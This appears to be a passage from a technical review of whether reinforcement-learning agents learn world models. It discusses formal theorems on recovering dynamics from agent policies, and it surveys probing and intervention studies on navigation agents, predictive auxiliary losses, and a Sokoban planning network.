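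For $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.068 when goals have 101 sub-goals and 0.034 when they have 401. An agent that can follow longer instructions must therefore encode more accurate dynamics. But for a rare event with $p = 0.01$ and 101 sub-goals, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than the event's probability, so even a competent agent need not know that the event can happen.

A second theorem covers myopic agents, which care only about the next state. Even when these agents are optimal, their choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Action values, by contrast, gave the probabilities directly when the discount factor was 0 and there was one indicator per state. Choices show only which action is better, not by how much. An agent that prefers an action with a 30% chance of reaching C to one with a 10% chance would make the same choice if the first chance were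 90%.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of their algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the recovered dynamics still fell at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that no agent can become general without learning a model of its world. This follows for agents as general as theirs, but that degree of generality is demanding. Letcher and colleagues put the number of goals required at the depth of the goals times the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which comes to 100,000 for goals of depth 50 in the 20-state environment. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent trained only to raise its score in one game, because that agent can't receive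 such goals as instructions. Richens and colleagues also point out that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

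For agents that randomise, the proof requires a failure rate $\delta$ below one half. Flipping a coin between the two bets achieves at least half of the best possible success rate, so an agent with $\delta = 1/2$ could be choosing purely by chance. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the bound is looser than for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for a deterministic agent. The agent chooses between betting that a transition will happen $r$ times in a row and betting that it will fail to happen $s$ times in a row. Suppose an optimal agent prefers betting on one success to betting on four failures in a row, but prefers three failures in a row to one success. The first choice implies that the transition probability $p$ is at least $(1-p)^4$, and the second that it is at most $(1-p)^3$, so $p$ lies between 0.276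 and 0.318. With these bets, the error shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$.

The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. It applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to hidden states and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually visit the relevant state often enough. It needs knowledge only to choose the first action, when it must know which of the two outcomes is more likely.

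Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent could achieve such a goal without realising it, and that a time penalty might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any of the dynamics. We can therefore infer little from the theorem about what an agent in a maze must learn from its camera images to find its way quickly.

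### Recoverable is not the same as readable

These theorems describe what an outside algorithm can infer from an agent's outputs across many states and goals. A probe reads only one hidden vector at a time, and no single vector need contain the information that the algorithm recovers from thousands of outputs. Even if one does, the information may be in a form that a small probe can't read.

The proofs for finite environments also apply to an agent with no hidden layers that only stores a table with one number for each state, action and goal. In a deterministic maze, its entry for moving north from a certain cell might be 0.31. That number alone doesn't identify the cell to the north. To identify it, an observer has to calculate the value of arriving in every cell and look for a match, which the agent never does.

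A goal-conditioned neural network usually takes the goal as an input, so each forward pass produces values for only one goal. P-learning compares values for many goals, but the network may never hold all those values in its activations at once.

A network with a separate linear head for each cumulant is a better candidate for probing. If it had one indicator cumulant per state and a discount factor of 0, its outputs would be the transition probabilities, and a linear probe on the last hidden layer could read them. With a discount factor of 0.99, each output also includes state visits over the next hundred or so steps. Separating out the first step requires the values of other states, which a probe on the current activations doesn't have.

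A network might still represent the dynamics internally. Letcher and colleagues cite a proof by Zhu and colleagues that in some environments, the transition rule is exponentially simpler than the optimal action values. A network with limited capacity could then benefit from representing the rule and computing the values from it. P-learning can't show whether a network does this, because it would recover the same dynamics from any network with the same outputs.

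P-learning also falls well short of Li and colleagues' standard for a world model, which requires a simple function of the hidden activations. P-learning instead trains a separate network on values from across the state space, using reward functions that the experimenters supply.

Richens and colleagues see it as an advantage that their algorithm uses only an agent's outputs. It needs no access to the network's activations and no labelled training examples, so it avoids the doubt about how much a trained probe has learned by itself. But they accept that probing can succeed where their method fails, because an agent might learn the dynamics well but plan badly with them, and its choices would then reveal little of what it has learned. To test for planning more directly, researchers have examined and altered the activations of agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

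## Probing agents trained with and without a prediction loss

Few studies have run the same probe on matching agents trained with and without a prediction loss, and in most of them the agents also differed in some other way.

### Position in a maze, with and without depth prediction

Piotr Mirowski and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*. Their agents searched first-person 3D mazes for a goal, and restarted from a random place each time they reached it. The baseline was A3C with a recurrent memory, trained only on reward. Other agents also learned one or both of these tasks:

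- **Depth prediction:** the agent estimates from the colour image how far away things are, at each point of a coarse 4-by-16 grid.
- **Loop closure:** the agent judges whether it has been in its present place before. The correct answer is yes if it is within about one square of an earlier position and has been more than two squares away in between.

Both tasks are about the present rather than the future. Loop closure is hard to detect without tracking position, but depth concerns only the current view.

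A linear probe then predicted which maze cell the agent was in. The small mazes have 50 cells, the large ones 135 and the I-shaped maze 77. The table gives the probe's accuracy for the highest-scoring agent of each kind.

| Maze | Reward only | Depth prediction | Depth prediction and loop closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| Large, fixed goal | 80.4% | 94.0% | 92.6% |
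| Small, goal moves between episodes | 51.1% | 85.5% | 83.7% |
| Large, goal moves between episodes | 33.4% | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| I-shaped | 87.8% | 62.3% | 61.0% |

In the first four mazes, the probe did better on the agents with auxiliary losses, and the gap was by far the largest when the goal moved. But these agents also received their own velocity, last action and last reward as inputs, and they had a second recurrent layer. An agent that receives its velocity can add it up over time to work out how far it has moved. Mirowski and colleagues did train an agent with these extras and no auxiliary loss, but they left it out of their decoding results, so the table can't separate the effect of the losses from that of the inputs.

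Probe accuracy also depends on the amount of training. An agent with a depth loss gets about twice as many gradient updates from the same number of frames, so Mirowski and colleagues trained both kinds of agent for twice as long in the large maze with a moving goal. The probe's accuracy on the reward-only agent rose from 33.4% to 64.1%, still below the 72.4% that the depth-predicting agent reached with half the frames. Mirowski and colleagues conclude that the auxiliary loss does more than speed up learning. They may be right, but extra training closed 31 points of the 39-point gap between the two agents, and the velocity input could account for the other 8.

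The pattern reverses in the I-shaped maze, where the agent starts in a central corridor and has to find a goal hidden at the end of one of four arms. Opposite arms look almost identical. The reward-only agent's position was much easier to decode than the depth-predicting agent's, but it scored 203 points to the other's 269. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the better agents did not need to tell opposite arms apart, since the same sequence of moves leads to the goal in either. When they plotted the activations of one agent with auxiliary losses, trips to the four goals formed two clusters instead of four. The probe also used only the upper of these agents' two recurrent layers, so the lower layer may have contained position information that the probe missed.

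*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes an agent with a recurrent memory in a survival game, trained on reward and on predicting its own displacement from its starting point. Without the prediction loss, a probe could not decode the agent's position on the map better than chance, although reward alone had made position decodable in Mirowski and colleagues' mazes. The result is weaker evidence about prediction in general, because the loss trained the network on almost the same information that the probe tested for.

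The difference can also be small. In five matched runs with hidden automata, Allchin measured a probe gap of 0.47 with a prediction loss and 0.38 without one.

### Contrastive prediction that takes actions into account

Depth and loop closure need correct answers from a simulator or a motion sensor. Contrastive predictive coding needs only the observations, but in its basic form it predicts what usually comes next, whatever the agent does. In *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, Guo, Azar and colleagues added the agent's actions:

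1. An image encoder and a recurrent network turn the history of images and actions into a vector $b_t$.
2. A second recurrent network starts from $b_t$ and reads the actions that the agent took over the next $f$ steps, where $f$ is a random number up to 30. It sees none of the images from those steps.
3. A small classifier receives the result together with one encoded image. It learns to output 1 if the image is the true one from $f$ steps ahead and 0 if it is a random image from the same batch.

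If the agent turns right for the next ten steps, the second network, which receives those actions as input, can help to pick out the true image only if $b_t$ contains information about what is on the agent's right. Without the actions, $b_t$ only has to support a prediction averaged over everything the agent might do.

Guo and colleagues wanted $b_t$ to work as a belief state, capturing how likely each possible situation is. They first tested this in a square room on a grid, where the agent moved at random and saw only the 5-by-5 patch around it. A probe on $b_t$ output a probability for every position and direction. The probabilities were spread out at first and narrowed only as the agent's moves ruled places out. When the agent saw a wall at step 32, the probabilities immediately concentrated on three neighbouring positions. After another 20 steps, only the correct position remained.

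A spread-out prediction from a probe is weak evidence that a network represents uncertainty, because a network that had lost information about the agent's position would produce one too. This case is more convincing because the prediction narrowed when new evidence arrived and excluded places the agent could not have reached.

Guo and colleagues then compared several prediction losses in four 3D environments. A random policy supplied all the data, so the losses could not affect the results by changing the agent's behaviour. In the most complex environment, a hilly landscape, the probe's error for position and direction was 1.59 with the new loss, 2.28 with the same loss without actions, and 1.83 for a network trained to predict the next frame. With contrastive predictions only one step ahead, the error was about 3.4 with or without actions. Predicting further ahead clearly helped, but the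 benefit of including actions is uncertain because the errors varied a lot and each figure comes from only two runs. In visually simpler environments, next-frame prediction matched or beat the contrastive losses.

None of the losses captured the positions of objects that moved to new places in each episode. Guo and colleagues suspected that the objects had too little effect on what the agent would see next, and tested this in a small room with two objects. In one version, the agent couldn't interact with them. In the other, touching either object sent the agent back to its starting place, which changed its whole view. Adding this interaction nearly halved the probe's error for object positions with the action-conditional loss, from 0.164 to 0.086, and lowered it from 0.148 to 0.108 with next-frame prediction. The probe could then still locate an object after the agent had turned and moved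 elsewhere, whereas without the interaction it could no longer do so as soon as the agent looked away.

The objects were equally visible in both rooms, so this is good evidence that a prediction loss leads an agent to store a fact in memory when the fact affects later observations. No agent in the study learned from reward, so the results can't show whether an agent would have learned the same facts that way.

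### SimCore and the map of a city

Gregor and colleagues' method, SimCore, predicts the future image itself instead of picking it out from others. Gregor, Rezende and colleagues (2019), in *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL*, start from the same kind of vector $b_t$ and simulate forward using only the agent's actions:

$$s^0 = b_t, \qquad s^{k+1} = \mathrm{RNN}(s^k, a_{t+k}).$$

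After $k$ steps, an image generator uses $s^k$ to assign a probability to the image the agent saw, and the loss is $-\log p(x_{t+k} \mid s^k)$. To save computation, the agent computes this loss for only a few randomly chosen starting points and future steps.

If $b_t$ always gives the right probabilities for the next image, chaining those predictions gives the right probabilities for the whole future, so predicting one step ahead should be enough in theory. But in a realistic 3D world, the last few frames almost determine the next one. An agent walking past a building can predict the next frame by shifting the current one slightly, so the loss sends almost no gradient into its long-term memory. To predict what it will see after walking around the building, the agent has to remember what was there.

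Distant predictions are also less certain, and a network trained with squared error learns to predict only the average outcome. If the tower around the corner is equally likely to be red or blue, such a network will draw it purple, while a generator that represents probabilities can assign each color a probability of one half. Gregor and colleagues therefore expected a generator to gain more from long-range prediction than a network that outputs one image.

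They tested this by having a hand-written policy explore a city of randomly placed coloured boxes. Like Guo and colleagues' experiments, this one used no reinforcement learning. They trained a position probe, as well as a decoder that drew the city from above using $b_t$ alone. New buildings appeared on the decoded map when the agent saw them and stayed there after it turned away. Predicting further ahead improved both position and map decoding, up to a point. As expected, the image generator's maps improved the most.

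The contrastive loss gave the most accurate positions at every prediction length but poor maps. One example map, from a network that predicted one step ahead with this loss, had an error of about 160, compared with about 117 for an example from the image generator, which predicted up to 12 steps ahead. The image-generating network also had a memory that merges new observations with what it already contains, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

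A second kind of memory keeps a vector from every past step, so it almost certainly contained enough information to draw the map. Yet the decoder produced worse maps from it than from the merging memory. Gregor and colleagues suggest that the information was there but hard to extract. This is a problem for all probing, because one network can score better than another by storing the same information in a form that is easier to decode.

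Maps were less reliable once the agents also learned from reward. In DeepMind Lab, map error varied widely during training. Longer predictions gave better maps but not higher scores, perhaps because the agents could steer by landmarks on the horizon. An agent that collected blocks in a large landscape formed a rough map, but parts of the map faded if the agent hadn't seen those areas for a while. Agents with SimCore learned faster than reward-only agents in DeepMind Lab and in a set of block-building tasks, but Gregor and colleagues report scores rather than maps for this comparison.

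### Questions about a room full of objects

In *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020) trained three agents with the same image encoder and recurrent memory. One learned only from reward. The other two each added a prediction loss, action-conditional contrastive prediction in one and SimCore in the other.

The agents explored an L-shaped room containing objects drawn at random from 50 types, such as chairs and teddy bears, in 10 colours. An agent earned 1 point for each object it visited for the first time. Once it had visited them all, every object became worth a point again. Each episode lasted 900 steps. The reward was meant to make the agents look at everything without favouring any object.

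At the end of the episode, the experimenters probed the agent's memory with questions in English, such as "What shape is the red object?" The probe was a second recurrent network that started from the agent's hidden state, read the question and produced a one-word answer. A stop-gradient kept the probe's training from changing the agent. The object was often out of view by then, so the probe usually had to rely on what the agent had kept in memory.

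Two further networks serve as comparisons. One received blank images, so its accuracy measures how well a network can do by guessing from the question alone. The other had no stop-gradient, so training on the questions could shape the agent's memory. The table gives accuracy over all nine kinds of question and for five of them individually.

| Agent | All questions | Shape | Colour | Number of objects of a colour | Colour of an object near another | Is there a certain object? |
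|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 29% | 4% | 10% | 24% | 9% | 63% |
| Reward only | 31% | 4% | 10% | 38% | 9% | 54% |
| Contrastive | 32% | 6% | 8% | 39% | 10% | 64% |
| SimCore | 60% | 72% | 81% | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Trained on the questions | 63% | 96% | 81% | 57% | 72% | 60% |

The overall averages understate the difference, because guesses on yes-or-no questions are often right. On questions about shape and colour, the probe did no better with the reward-only agent than with blank images, but it was right about three-quarters of the time with the SimCore agent. The SimCore agent scored higher than the agent trained on the questions in a few categories, so the question-trained agent is only a rough upper bound. Das and colleagues suggest that the question-trained agent had to trade the different questions off against each other and against exploring.

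All three agents visited every object more than once per episode on average, so the reward-only agent did not fail because it had missed the objects. Das and colleagues also varied how many computation steps the probe could use on each answer. Increasing the number up to 12 improved accuracy for the SimCore agent, but no number raised the reward-only agent above chance, so a weak probe did not explain the failure either.

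The researchers also tested the probe on combinations of colour and shape that it had not been trained on. For one version of the shape question, its training included questions about blue cars and green tables but none about blue tables. With SimCore, the probe was somewhat less accurate on the new combinations than in training but still far above chance, so it had not just memorised pairs of questions and answers. Das and colleagues then repeated the main experiment in a DeepMind Lab room with different objects and no retuning. SimCore again did best, and the contrastive and reward-only agents were well behind and close to each other.

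This experiment is the clearest evidence that a prediction loss can put facts into an agent's memory that reward does not. But the agent had no reward-based reason to remember shapes or colours, since a red chair and a blue teddy bear were each worth a point. The reward did depend on how many objects were in the room, which may be why the reward-only agent beat guessing on the counting questions, scoring 38% on them compared with 24% on the colour questions. An agent that earned points only for red objects would probably have learned something about colour. The experiment shows that an agent trained only on reward doesn't learn facts that the reward doesn't depend on, but how well it learns the facts it needs is still an open question.

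Better exploration alone is not enough to explain SimCore's results. Both predictive agents explored more efficiently and earned more reward than the reward-only agent, so they may have trained on more varied views of the objects, which could have helped the probe. But the probe still couldn't identify the objects the contrastive agent had seen.

### Why contrastive prediction finds places but not objects

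The contrastive loss did improve the agent's memory in one respect, since Das and colleagues could reconstruct a top-down view of the room more accurately from the contrastive agent than from the reward-only agent. However, the contrastive agent's memory lacked the identity of the objects.

The reason is probably the same as in the example of mazes with different wall colours, where one easy clue was enough to pick out the true image. Suppose the network can predict the agent's future position and heading, and this alone lets it give the right answer a probability of 0.99. The loss is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, compared with 0.69 for a network that guesses. Learning that the chair by the window is red can reduce the loss by at most another 0.01, so the network gets almost no gradient for learning it.

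SimCore has no such shortcut, because it has to predict the pixels. If a red chair takes up 5% of the image and the generator predicts a blue one, that 5% is wrong every time the chair comes into view, however well the generator predicts the agent's position. This error keeps producing a gradient until the memory contains the chair's colour.

Gregor and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their city maps. Tracking its location helps the network distinguish one moment of an episode from another, while cities vary so much that the network can tell them apart without a map. If so, the choice of wrong images should matter. Das and colleagues tried taking them from the same episode or from any episode in the batch, and varied their number and how far ahead the agent predicted. None of these versions answered questions better than chance, but much harder wrong images, such as the true image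 with the chair recoloured, might still force the network to learn colours.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with teleporting objects shows that a network trained with contrastive prediction can store facts about objects when the agent's future view depends on them. But the network needed to remember only where the objects were, because both kinds of object had the same effect.

### Giving every agent the same experience

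In Das and colleagues' study, each agent still chose its own training data. Fang and Stachenfeld (2023), in *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain*, avoided this in their main experiments by having a random policy collect the data for every agent. The agents learned action values for reaching a hidden reward on an 8-by-8 grid. The first had no auxiliary loss. The second had a negative-sampling loss, which pushes the representations of randomly chosen states apart. The third had that loss and a predictive one:

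$$L_+ = \big\|p_t - (z_{t+1} + \gamma\,p_{t+1})\big\|^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the encoder's output, and $p_t$ is the network's prediction from $z_t$ and the agent's action. With $\gamma = 0$, the network predicts its next representation. With a larger $\gamma$, it predicts a discounted sum of future representations, as Bagatella and colleagues' network does.

The second agent controls for the possibility that an auxiliary loss helps only by preventing collapse. Both auxiliary losses kept states more distinct than training on reward alone did. But when Fang and Stachenfeld shrank the encoder's output, only the agent with the predictive loss still learned the task well, so part of the benefit came from prediction itself.

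The three encoders also arranged the grid differently. With no auxiliary loss, states near the reward took up much of the representation space. Negative sampling spread the states out evenly but didn't keep neighbouring states close together. With the predictive loss, the arrangement resembled the real grid. The input was an overhead picture of the grid that already showed the agent's position, so a flexible enough probe might have recovered the position from all three encoders. The predictive loss affected how the encoder arranged the positions more than whether it encoded them.

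Fang and Stachenfeld then froze each encoder and gave the agent a new task. When they moved the reward, agents with a larger $\gamma$ adapted faster. When they scrambled the connections between states, agents with a predictive loss did worse than the one with only negative sampling. This is some of the best evidence that the predictive loss made the encoder represent the grid's transitions, because the change should not have hurt a representation that contained only positions.

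The agents in the scrambling test had chosen some of their own actions during training, and the harm grew as they acted less randomly. The encoder had therefore learned partly what tended to happen under the agent's own policy, as in the proofs about self-prediction under a fixed policy. In another test, the benefit of the predictive loss disappeared as the grid's transitions became more random.

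### Comparison with the hippocampus and visual cortex

Fang and Stachenfeld also compared the parts of their network with regions of the brain. The prediction module stood for the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation, and the encoder for the visual cortex. The network that estimates action values stood for the striatum, which neuroscientists associate with learning from reward.

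Some cells in an animal's hippocampus respond only when it is in a particular place. Many units in the trained prediction module did the same, but such units were much rarer in the agent without auxiliary losses. On a circular track, the places that units responded to shifted slightly against the direction of travel, as they do in rats. Prediction explains this shift. If the agent always reaches position 10 from position 9, a unit that responds at 10 comes to respond at 9 because 10 is next.

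A third similarity involves a maze where the animal runs up a central corridor and alternates between turning left and right on successive trials. Hippocampal activity in the corridor differs between left-turn and right-turn trials, most strongly at the start and towards the end. The agents received a fading trace of past observations, which was enough to produce the difference at the start. Only the agent with the predictive loss also showed the difference at the end, just before the turn.

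These comparisons are weaker than they look. In the maze experiment, the agent without auxiliary losses had an untrained prediction module with random weights. The difference shows that, as expected, a trained predictor resembles the hippocampus more than an untrained one, but it doesn't show how the loss affected the shared encoder.

The visual cortex comparison is a better test, because training shaped the encoder in both agents. Researchers had found cells in monkeys' visual cortex that preferred one image to another, meaning they responded to it more strongly, and then showed the monkeys sequences in which the preferred image turned into the other. The cells' preference weakened at the point where the images switched. Fang and Stachenfeld linked preferred and non-preferred places on the grid in the same way. The encoder units changed much as the monkeys' cells had, and significantly more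 with the predictive loss than without it. Reward also affected the encoder. After training on a track with two kinds of corridor, slightly more units preferred the rewarded kind, as in mice.

Fang and Stachenfeld include the striatum in their analogy, but they did not examine the representations in its counterpart, the value network, and leave that comparison to future work. They propose that the hippocampus may help an animal both by planning ahead and by training the representations that other regions use, much as an auxiliary loss trains an encoder. The similarities make this plausible, but other learning rules might produce the same patterns.

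### The hidden losses in Capture the Flag

The best-known example of decoded game knowledge comes from a DeepMind agent that beat strong human players at Capture the Flag in a version of the first-person game Quake III. Two teams try to steal each other's flags on randomly generated maps. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments in the past, present and future. Linear probes could decode the answers to many of these 200 questions from the agent's memory. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, where guessing scores 50%. The equivalent probe on a simpler agent trained by playing against itself scored 70%.

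Jaderberg and colleagues write that these concepts emerged "purely through RL-based training", since nobody had trained the agent to answer the questions. According to the supplementary material, every agent in the study, including the simpler ones, also trained on two of UNREAL's auxiliary losses, pixel control and reward prediction, so the result doesn't show that reward alone was enough. Because all the agents had these losses, the gap between 91% and 70% must come from other differences, such as the stronger agent's memory, its evolved rewards and its training against a varied population of opponents.

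The agent could still have learned a great deal about the flags from reward. The stronger agent had a separate internal reward for each of 13 events, including a teammate picking up the flag and an opponent returning one. To estimate its future reward, it had to track who held each flag. The observations are a third possible source, because the game shows the flags' status on screen. Jaderberg and colleagues found that one unit that responded when an opponent held the flag was sometimes sensitive to this display.

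Their comparison with an untrained network shows only the combined effect of reward and the auxiliary losses. To separate the two, they would have needed to probe a matching agent trained without pixel control and reward prediction.

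## Probing agents trained on reward alone

The Capture the Flag case shows that anyone who credits an agent's knowledge to reward has to check its training losses first. The agents below were trained only on the task reward, except that some had standard extra terms that keep the policy from settling too early or keep the network's outputs small. These terms contain no facts about the environment.

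### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans and colleagues, in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera and no touch sensor. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own exact position and heading, all relative to the start, along with their last action and a signal that they were close to the goal. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. A recurrent memory fed a policy head and a value head, and no part of the network was laid out like a map.

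The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route and a failed trip counts as zero. A hand-written rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits had a path efficiency of 46%, even when it was given the better way round each wall in advance.

To find out how far back the agents' memory goes, Wijmans and colleagues cleared the memory and gave the network only the most recent observations. With only the current observation, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until the network had the last thousand steps, in which an agent covers about 89 metres. A linear probe on the memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and ten of the 3,072 memory units were enough for 96%.

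They then took an agent's final memory after it had reached its goal and gave it to a second agent with the same design, which started the same trip. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%. Second agents that started with a blank memory, or with the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same route, were both 13 points less efficient. These are better controls than the first agent's 62.9%, because the second agent was tested only on trips that the first had completed. The transplant helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, so the memory was more than a recording of moves to repeat.

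The second agent mostly saved distance by leaving out the first agent's detours. It also crossed parts of the floor that the first agent had not. On trips where the first agent was inefficient, the second was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the earlier path, and 0.55 metres on the return trip. Those distances are only one or two steps, so they are better evidence that the second agent cut corners than that it found new routes.

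Finally, a separate network, the decoder, used the agent's memory to predict the floor plan within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and real open floor (the area in both plans divided by the area in either) averaged 32.5%, against 12.5% with the memory of an untrained network. Some of the predicted map came from what the decoder had learned about typical houses. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often added a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor. But the decoder had the same chance to learn about houses in both cases, so the 20-point gap came from how training had changed the agent's memory.

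### What the sensor and the reward supplied

The position sensor gave the agents much of the information they needed to map their surroundings. They never had to estimate where they were, and a list of past positions is already a map of the floor they had walked on. The sensor also revealed walls indirectly, because an agent that tries to move forward but stays in place has hit something. But the untrained network received the same positions, and its memory was much less useful, so the agents had to learn how to store this information.

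The reward is a less obvious source of information about the floor plan. At every step, the simulator used the complete floor plan to calculate the shortest walkable route to the goal, and rewarded the agent for each metre by which that route got shorter. Suppose the goal is 3 metres away through a wall, but 9 metres away on foot. A step towards the door earns about 0.25, while a step towards the wall may earn a negative reward. Ignoring discounting and a tiny penalty per step, the agent earns 9 for closing the distance, whatever route it takes, and another 2.5 for arriving, which makes 11.5. The value head therefore has to learn to predict about 11.5, rather than the 5.5 it would get from the straight-line distance, and it can do this only if the memory contains information about the wall.

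So this reward comes close to directly training the agents to build a map. It can't have supplied the maps of the test houses, since the agents had never been in them and received no reward there. But during training it gave the network constant feedback about which way the walls ran. The experiments don't show that a reward given only on arrival would have produced the same maps.

The memories of agents with a depth camera gave slightly worse maps than an untrained network's by the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better ones by a measure that weights open and blocked floor equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues call this inconclusive. They suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the doorway has less need to remember it.

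A decoder could also predict the blind agents' positions about ten steps ahead, but much further ahead it did no better than when given the memory from an unrelated trip. An agent that could foresee a dead end would not walk into it. Testing for knowledge of the distant future requires an environment where the agent can see everything it needs to plan.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target makes the level unsolvable. The whole board is visible, and moves have no random effects. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that solves 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. It was trained with actor-critic losses, penalties on large outputs and weights,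 and a term to keep the policy varied, but no loss for predicting boards or moves.

The network is a stack of three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and updates them three times before each action. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on these numbers, one square at a time, to answer two questions:

- From which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if it ever does?
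- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if it ever does?

Each probe has only 160 parameters and sees only one square's activations, so it can't work out a route by itself. The probes did far better than probes on the same square of the raw board, but that baseline is easy to beat because the recurrent layers can bring in information from the rest of the board. The stronger evidence is that the probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, including moves the agent makes much later.

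The agent doesn't seem to store its plan as a list of moves. Bush and colleagues probed for each of the agent's actions from two to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes of the raw board, even though they took the whole layer as input and had 10,240 parameters. A researcher who tried only these probes might have concluded that the agent doesn't plan.

The plan also improves when the agent has more time to compute before acting. The experimenters made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates with no new observations. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour became more accurate over those updates. Across training, the probes' accuracy correlated closely with the number of extra levels the agent solved when given this time.

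Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent for longer, again with only actor-critic losses and the usual penalties. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. It apparently learned to do this to gain time to plan. The decoded plan was worse than usual when these circles began, and improved faster during them. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles.

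### Changing the plan

Li and colleagues call a world model causal only if it still predicts some aspect of the network's output when researchers change the activations. The memory transplants don't establish whether the blind agents' maps meet this criterion, because they replaced the entire memory at once.

The Sokoban experiments are more precise. A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and Bush and colleagues added it to the activations $g$ at one square:

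$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along part of the short route and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

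| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, so some of the effect comes from simply disturbing the short route. But the remaining effect is large, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

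These levels were simple and made by hand. On hard levels from a standard collection, Taufeeque and colleagues found that editing a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time. The agent often refused pushes that would obviously ruin the level, but the edit worked for at least one of the three alternative directions 82.5% of the time. Editing the agent's own direction worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% for at least one alternative, although the probe for it had predicted the agent's path fairly well (an F1 score of 72.3%, against 86.4% for boxes). That probe therefore decoded information that had little effect on behaviour, at least in the form the probe found.

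### Kernels that move a box one square

A decoded plan is knowledge of only one possible future. An arrow pointing right on a square means that the agent will push the box right, but it doesn't indicate what would happen if the agent pushed the box up instead. The activations alone therefore show only that the Sokoban agents have plans, and evidence that they know the environment's dynamics has to come from how the network makes those plans.

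In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced this in the weights of the 2024 network and found they didn't need probes. Of the 96 numbers the network keeps for each square, 59 belong to what they call path channels, most of which represent a box or the agent moving in a particular direction. When they stopped these channels from carrying information over from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

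The network builds a path with small grids of weights, called kernels, that carry activation from one square to the next. Suppose a box is at column 3 and the "box moves right" channel is active there. A kernel passes that activation to column 4, where the box would be after the push, and the next update passes it to column 5. Other kernels work backwards from the targets, and weaker ones let a path turn a corner. If the path reaches a wall, the wall contributes a negative activation that stops it. The negative activation can also spread back along the path and erase it, so another route can replace it. When the researchers forced the activation at one wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

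Another set of weights copies the path for pushing a box down, shifted one square up, into a channel for the agent moving down. The shift is correct because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down.

These weights encode knowledge of dynamics, namely where a box ends up after each kind of push, what blocks it and where the agent has to stand, and the network uses them to choose its actions. Taufeeque and colleagues cautiously report finding "some components of a transition model". Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks trained from different random starts.

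The rule for moving a box is in the weights, though, while the activations hold the paths that result from applying it, so a probe on the hidden layer would detect the plan but not the rule. Similarly, in the proofs about self-prediction, part of the model of a random walk was in the predictor rather than the encoder.

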